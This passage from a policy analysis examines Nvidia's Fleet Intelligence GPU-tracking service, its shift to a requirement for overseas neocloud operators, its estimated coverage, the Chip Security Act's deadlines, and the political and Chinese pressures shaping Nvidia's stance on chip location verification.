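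Even on the newest chips, the service can report only on machines that someone has registered. An operator could register 1,000 GPUs in Singapore and leave another 1,000 unregistered. Nvidia could catch this by comparing the signed identities with its sales records, as Apple does with its record of Google's servers. But it would need to know who has each chip after any resale.

#### From optional to compulsory

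Nvidia first presented the service as a way to keep data centers running smoothly. In December 2025, the company described it as opt-in and installed by customers, and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that Nvidia had opposed a proposal to put tracking devices in the hardware.

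An early access program followed, apparently under the name GPU Health. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN were among the early users. In May 2026, about five months after the first press report, Nvidia made the service available for free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-center GPUs.

Nvidia first required registration with Fleet Intelligence in Southeast Asia. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that computing providers there would have to register to become official Nvidia cloud partners. A provider could still refuse, but it would give up that status.

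On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require all "non-US Neocloud providers", cloud companies outside the US that mainly rent out GPUs, to use the service. It would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites in person after delivery.

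Nvidia's optional tool became a requirement for a whole class of customers just under a year after it was first reported. Google took about as long to make Android's optional key attestation mandatory. Nvidia can use access to scarce chips as leverage, as Google did with access to its app store.

This kind of leverage seems to work on at least some customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the wider tightening of export rules would slow business with honest customers, but said the company would "by all means" adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

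The passage on Fleet Intelligence in Nvidia's announcement gives no start date for the rule and no penalty for refusing, and it doesn't make clear whether neoclouds must register chips they already own. These details will decide how much the rule achieves. The rule also covers only neoclouds, so it doesn't apply to a company that buys GPUs for its own use, and a smuggler could pose as one.

#### How many GPUs it covers

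Nvidia said on November 30 that Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 data-center GPUs. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's own figures of 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs shipped through October 2025, not counting China. Coverage of 100,000 would be 1.4% of those 7 million.

That share is too high, because Nvidia has shipped many more GPUs since October 2025. Its revenue can give a rough idea of how many:

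- NVIDIA took in $68.1 billion in the quarter to January 2026. By the quarter to October 2026, the figure was $115.8 billion, of which data centers provided $107.6 billion, according to NVIDIA.
- If revenue rose steadily between those quarters, the four quarters together brought in about $360 billion.
- If data centers provided 92% of that, and computing products (as opposed to networking) made up 80% to 85% of data-center revenue, as in recent years, Nvidia sold about $275 billion of computing products.
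- At $40,000 to $50,000 per GPU, a little above Epoch AI's range for the newest Blackwell systems in 2025, that comes to between 5.5 and 7 million GPUs.

| GPUs shipped | Number | Share that 100,000 represents |
|---|---|---|
| To October 2025, by Nvidia's count | 7 million | 1.4% |
| To October 2026, with the estimate above | About 13 million | 0.8% |

Fleet Intelligence therefore covers about 1% of the GPUs it could cover. Nvidia said "over 100,000", but even 200,000 would be only about 1.5%. Some of the 13 million GPUs may not be installed yet.

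This is even lower than the share of Android devices with StrongBox, but the service had been generally available for only about six months. Large cloud companies may also have had little use for it, since they have their own tools for monitoring their machines. The low share is therefore weak evidence that operators object to being tracked, and better evidence that an optional service spreads slowly when customers don't especially need it, even if it's free.

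The new rule should raise the share, but probably to well under a fifth. Countries other than the United States and China have received roughly 18% of the AI computing power added since 2022. Non-US neoclouds own only part of that, and some of it runs on chips from companies other than Nvidia. This estimate assumes that the world's Nvidia GPUs are spread in a similar way.

Still, those GPUs are more useful to check than most. Before the rule, Fleet Intelligence covered operators who had volunteered, who are the least likely to be hiding anything. Southeast Asian companies that rent out GPUs are much closer to the known smuggling routes.

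### Foster's account of what Nvidia said in private

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has designed computer chips, has argued for some time that Nvidia could track its products. In May 2025, he told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed to do so, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they responded to the subject of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", but that the company never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

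The account comes from one person, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, who has an interest in showing that its demands are reasonable. It's also unclear what Nvidia said it could do. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), the bill as drafted would accept site inspections or statements from companies as well as signals from the chips. Nvidia already inspects customers' sites, so it could truthfully say it was able to comply even if it had no location check that could withstand an attack.

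But Foster's account is easy to believe about basic software tracking, because Nvidia had already demonstrated such software by the end of 2025. Nothing in the account shows that Nvidia also called Foster's stricter plan feasible. That plan would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before the chip could connect.

Foster also said that he had not asked Nvidia's representatives why the company didn't adopt tracking voluntarily.

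### Ability and willingness

| | Signed firmware | Mining limit | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Nvidia | Nvidia, with card makers using its new chips | Nvidia and every operator |
| Time taken | In every main new design from September 2014 | About eight months to reach nearly all new desktop cards of its generation | About five months from first report to general release, and almost a year to the worldwide rule for neoclouds |
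| Share reached | Practically all AI accelerators sold since 2022 | Nearly all new desktop cards of its generation by late 2021 | About 1% of the GPUs shipped |
| Could owners refuse it? | No | No | Yes, until Nvidia began to require it in November 2026 |

Nvidia can spread a restriction quickly, as it did with signed firmware and the mining limiter, even though other companies build most of the cards that contain its gaming chips. Like Google with Android, it controlled something that the manufacturers couldn't do without. A lack of vertical integration has not been much of an obstacle for features that Nvidia can put in the chip, its firmware and its driver.

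None of the three cases shows that Nvidia can build a restriction that skilled attackers can't break. The mining limiter is the only one that large numbers of owners had a financial reason to attack, and it failed. Fleet Intelligence has not yet been tested in this way, because until November its users had chosen to install it.

The evidence on willingness comes mostly from timing. In May 2025, Fortune quoted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In October 2026, when MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia avoided the question and called the known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. Weeks later, it made the tool compulsory for overseas neoclouds, specifically to combat smuggling.

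Political pressure is a much better explanation for the change than a technical breakthrough, because the service had been on general release since May. Press reports had raised new questions about Nvidia's chips reaching China, and Huang was about to testify before Congress. Bloomberg described the new measures as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

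Nvidia could probably have required Fleet Intelligence for overseas neoclouds several months earlier, and perhaps from the day of the general release. So for software that reports on a chip, the main limit in 2026 was probably Nvidia's willingness to require it. Nvidia could have had honest reasons to wait. It may have wanted to test the service with volunteers before requiring it, and Chinese regulators had already questioned the company about possible back doors.

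Huang now accepts that Nvidia has a part to play in stopping smuggling. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators on December 3 that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That is true of a smuggler who never registers a chip, but it is a less convincing reason for leaving the service optional, since Nvidia decides who gets its chips and on what terms.

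## Laws, customers and rival governments as influences on Nvidia

Apple sold the Secure Enclave to the people it protected. A governance feature on an AI accelerator may do nothing for the buyer and could restrict how they use the chip. Nvidia therefore needs another reason to add one, which could come from US law, foreign governments or customers with their own uses for attestation.

### Who gains and who pays

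| Feature | Who gains most | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Enclave | iPhone owners, and Apple through sales | Apple, which designs it |
| Confidential computing | Customers who rent GPUs, and Nvidia through sales | Operators, who have to set it up |
| Location verification | Export-control agencies, and honest buyers if it makes licenses easier to get | Operators, who have to install it, and Nvidia if buyers object |
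| Operating license | Whoever issues the license | Owners, whose chips slow down without one |

The equipment for location verification is cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that the world would need 100 to 500 new timing servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is well above the estimate of under $1 million that Ansari cites, but Nvidia's data-center business takes in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes.

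Nvidia would also lose few sales if smuggling stopped. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months of 2025. That is about 2% of Nvidia's $46.7 billion revenue in the quarter to July 2025. While its chips are scarce, Nvidia could probably sell most of those chips to other buyers.

The larger risk is that honest customers abroad will trust Nvidia less. Transformer reports that Nvidia treats worries about back doors and tracking as the same problem, because both could reduce its market share. If Nvidia were the only chip company to add a governance feature, it would take that risk while the US government got most of the benefit. A law would spread the risk by applying the same rule to AMD and other American chip companies.

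### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a later version as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for data-center AI chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China.

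The June version lists four kinds of mechanism:

1. Periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site.
2. Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organization that Commerce considers reliable. American companies and their subsidiaries would also have to certify that they keep secure control of the chips.
3. Location checks that use trusted servers and secure software or firmware.
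4. Any other method that gives Commerce strong evidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce would decide which of these to accept, and could set different rules for different regions and companies. It could therefore carry out the law without Nvidia adding anything to its chips. An earlier version from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), dated August 2025, instead called for a mechanism that "permits location verification".

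Inspections alone could be easy to evade. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move its chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sensible, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason. A location check avoids this problem because a server can run one at any time.

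The June version also addresses some of Nvidia's objections. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. Commerce could waive the rules only if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, they conflicted with national security, and its other export powers could not deal with the competition from foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a detailed analysis at least 30 days before waiving them.

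Honest buyers might benefit, because Commerce would have to report any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that have the mechanisms. This resembles CNAS's plan to reward security features with market access, though a recommendation is much weaker than a commitment.

#### The deadlines and the engineering

The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first requirement. By July 2025, a marked-up draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), had changed this to one year. The first study of stronger mechanisms also moved, from one year after enactment in the Office of Representative Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) to two years. These are the latest dates the June version would allow if the bill became law in December 2026:

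| Time after enactment | What is due | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports which mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes draft regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Exported AI chips must have a mechanism | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Commerce completes its first study of stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| 4 years | Commerce may require stronger mechanisms, based on that study | December 2030 |

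A year should be enough to introduce a software location check. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the check could take as little as six months, and James Petrie told the publication that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. The one-year requirement covers only methods that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Critics of the original 180-day deadline said that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, which would be a good objection if the rule required new circuits.

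The later deadline may leave companies too little time to develop adequate hardware security. CNAS estimates that the work would take 18 months to four years. Companies that started when the bill became law would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, but they would have little legal reason to start before Commerce completed its study. If they waited until December 2028, they would finish between mid-2030 and the end of 2032, possibly two years after Commerce's deadline for imposing the requirement.

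Stronger mechanisms might never become compulsory. Rehman notes that Commerce "shall" require them under the May 2025 version, but only "may" under the version a House committee approved in March 2026. Under the March version, the final rule also had to require reports to Commerce whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be. The June version softened this too, so that the rule "may include" that requirement. Without such reports, Commerce might not learn that a check had failed.

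The one-year wait also limits which chips are covered, because those already abroad when it ends would need a mechanism only if someone re-exported them or transferred them within a country. If AI computing power keeps doubling every nine months, about 60% of what is in use in December 2027 will have been sold during the preceding year. Commerce could cover more chips by acting before its deadline.

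### The defense bill and the December hearing

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to the bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act* (wtfvote.us). In July, Senate negotiators planned to add it and two other chip export bills to their version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

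Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills to the final defense bill on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders, and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. As of December 5, the Chip Security Act was therefore likely to become law soon, but Congress had not passed the final bill, and its wording could still differ from the June version.

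Scott gave this approval shortly before opening a hearing with Jensen Huang. Huang told the committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), though in May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and planned to tell senators that it had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China (CBS News, 2026, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*). On tracking, he pointed to Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia had made compulsory for overseas neoclouds three days earlier.

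Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, was skeptical of Nvidia's change of tone. In 2025, Nvidia had lobbied Congress to remove his similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defense bill. Banks said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang did not recall the comment, according to Faisal.

In his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), Scott also cited reports that Chinese developers were using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Location verification can't solve this problem because the chips are in the approved country. The AI Overwatch Act covers remote access separately.

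### China and the H20

The H20 is a weaker accelerator that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the chip. The regulator mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. According to Transformer, the Chip Security Act also contributed to Chinese concerns. In response, Nvidia publicly denied that its chips had back doors, kill switches or spyware.

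H20 sales collapsed before the summons, so the summons did not cause the collapse. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license for every H20 sale to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter before the rule took effect. In the next quarter, which ended four days before the summons, it sold none to customers in China.

The summons may have helped prevent a recovery in H20 sales. In July, the US government said it would grant licenses after all, and in August it agreed to do so for a share of the revenue. But Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. By then, Chinese officials were also urging companies to avoid the chip, and Beijing wanted them to buy from Chinese suppliers. Nvidia blamed geopolitical problems and stronger competition in China. The sales figures don't show whether, or how much, the security accusation added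 to these other pressures.

The stronger H200 has had similar problems, although it drew no such summons. The Trump administration allowed its sale to China, but Nvidia has stopped selling it there under license. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though sales of less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion last quarter, about 2% of the company's total. This suggests general policy in Washington and Beijing matters more to Nvidia's Chinese sales than suspicion about one feature.

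The summons still shows that refusing to add a governance feature doesn't fully protect Nvidia from suspicion. The regulator summoned the company before Congress had passed the Chip Security Act, over a chip that Nvidia said had no back door.

### Whether other foreign buyers would leave

Whether governance features will drive buyers away depends on what else they could buy. Choosing AMD wouldn't let a buyer avoid the Chip Security Act's requirement, because AMD's exported chips would need a security mechanism too. The main alternative would be a Chinese company such as Huawei.

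There is some evidence that this could become a problem. Transformer cites 2025 reports that China planned to triple its production of AI chips in 2026, and notes the growth of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. As Chinese companies produce more, they might have chips to spare for export. The Chinese government also opposes the American bills. In July 2026, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But Liu was responding to all three bills, including the limits on chipmaking equipment, so the statement is weak evidence of how governments elsewhere would react to location checks.

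The Clipper chip is a useful historical comparison. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in its back door, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Buyers could easily do without Clipper because ordinary phones worked just as well. A company that needs thousands of leading AI chips has far fewer choices. Unlike Clipper's back door, a location check doesn't give the government access to the owner's data.

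So far, there is little sign of buyers leaving. Nvidia's software for locating chips became public in December 2025, and the company's quarterly revenue rose about 70% between January and October 2026. Epoch AI found no evidence of significant Huawei sales outside China. However, this evidence doesn't test the argument properly, because the software was optional for most of that time and demand for AI chips was very strong. The new rule for neoclouds will be a better test, especially if customers in Southeast Asia start getting good offers from Chinese suppliers.

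For the next year or two, a light software check seems unlikely to cost Nvidia much business outside China. Operating licenses are riskier, as is any feature that arrives after Chinese chips become competitive.

### Customers who want attestation for themselves

Some of Nvidia's customers already want proof of what its chips are doing. A hospital that rents GPUs may want to know that the cloud company can't read its patients' records. An AI developer may want to run a valuable model in someone else's data center without letting the operator copy it. Apple had a similar reason to demand attestation from Google's servers for Private Cloud Compute.

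This demand would fund much of what a regulator needs. Both uses require a secret key inside the GPU, certificates that lead back to Nvidia, and a way to reject chips whose keys have leaked. Both must also work when the operator can't be trusted. Any improvement that helps stop a cloud company from spying on its customers could also make it harder for a smuggler to fake a chip's identity.

Ordinary attestation would not reveal smuggling. A smuggled H100 is a genuine Nvidia chip and can run approved firmware, so it could pass attestation in Shenzhen just as it could in Singapore. An export-control agency also needs the chip's location or a record of who bought it. The June version of the Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but would not require it to.

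Some customers might also want location checks. Banks and government agencies in countries with data localization laws, which require certain data to stay within the country, might prefer measured evidence of location to a cloud company's promise. Location checks could also help large operators find lost or stolen equipment. The June version would require Commerce to study possible benefits, including better inventory management.

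Customers with these needs would mostly choose operators willing to provide proof. An operator with smuggled chips could still serve customers who didn't ask for proof. Commercial demand could therefore lead Nvidia to build the technology and large cloud companies to use it, but someone would still have to require other operators to use it. Similarly, key attestation became standard on new Android phones only after Google required it.

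### Whether ability or pressure moved Nvidia

The third view is that Nvidia has the means but lacks a reason. If that is right, its position should have changed when outside pressure changed, even if its technology stayed the same.

| Date | Technology | Pressure | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Chips contain much of what tracking needs, according to Foster | Lawmakers introduce the Chip Security Act | Huang denies any evidence of diversion |
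| July and August 2025 | No known change | China summons Nvidia over the H20 | Nvidia rejects back doors and kill switches |
| December 2025 | Nvidia has working location software | Reports of smuggling continue | Nvidia offers its monitoring service as an option |
| May 2026 | The service is on general release | A House committee has approved the Act 42–0 | The service stays optional |
| November 2026 | No known major change | Congress prepares to add the Act to the defense bill and question Huang | Nvidia requires the service for overseas neoclouds |

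Technical progress explains the change in December 2025, because Nvidia couldn't offer software it hadn't built. Pressure from Congress and federal agencies better explains the change in November 2026. By the end of that month, federal investigators were examining whether companies had illegally rerouted Nvidia's chips, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

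Nvidia's lobbying is further evidence, but it is harder to interpret. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two companies were asking the Trump administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions in the defense bill. Nvidia already offered a monitoring service, so a lack of technology can't have been its main reason to oppose a basic tracking rule. But the provisions also included the AI Overwatch Act's ban on sales to China, which would affect Nvidia's revenue much more and may have been the company's main concern.

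China's influence may also have weakened. In the summer of 2025, Nvidia still hoped to sell billions of dollars' worth of H20s there, so it had good reason to reassure Beijing. By November 2026, it had told investors to expect nothing from China, so it had much less to lose by helping US officials find its chips. Nvidia has not given this as a reason, but it fits the timing.

Pressure from Washington also varies. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification, and later that year the administration relaxed controls on some of Nvidia's chips. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was no need for further limits on sales of older Nvidia chips to China (ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). A law would be harder to reverse than a policy, but the June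 version of the bill leaves so much to the Commerce Department that an administration uninterested in the subject could settle for occasional inspections.

The third view is therefore mostly right about software Nvidia has already built. There is much less evidence that pressure would make the company develop hardware that can resist a skilled attacker. That work would cost far more, and the Chip Security Act, as drafted in June, sets no deadline for Nvidia to finish it.
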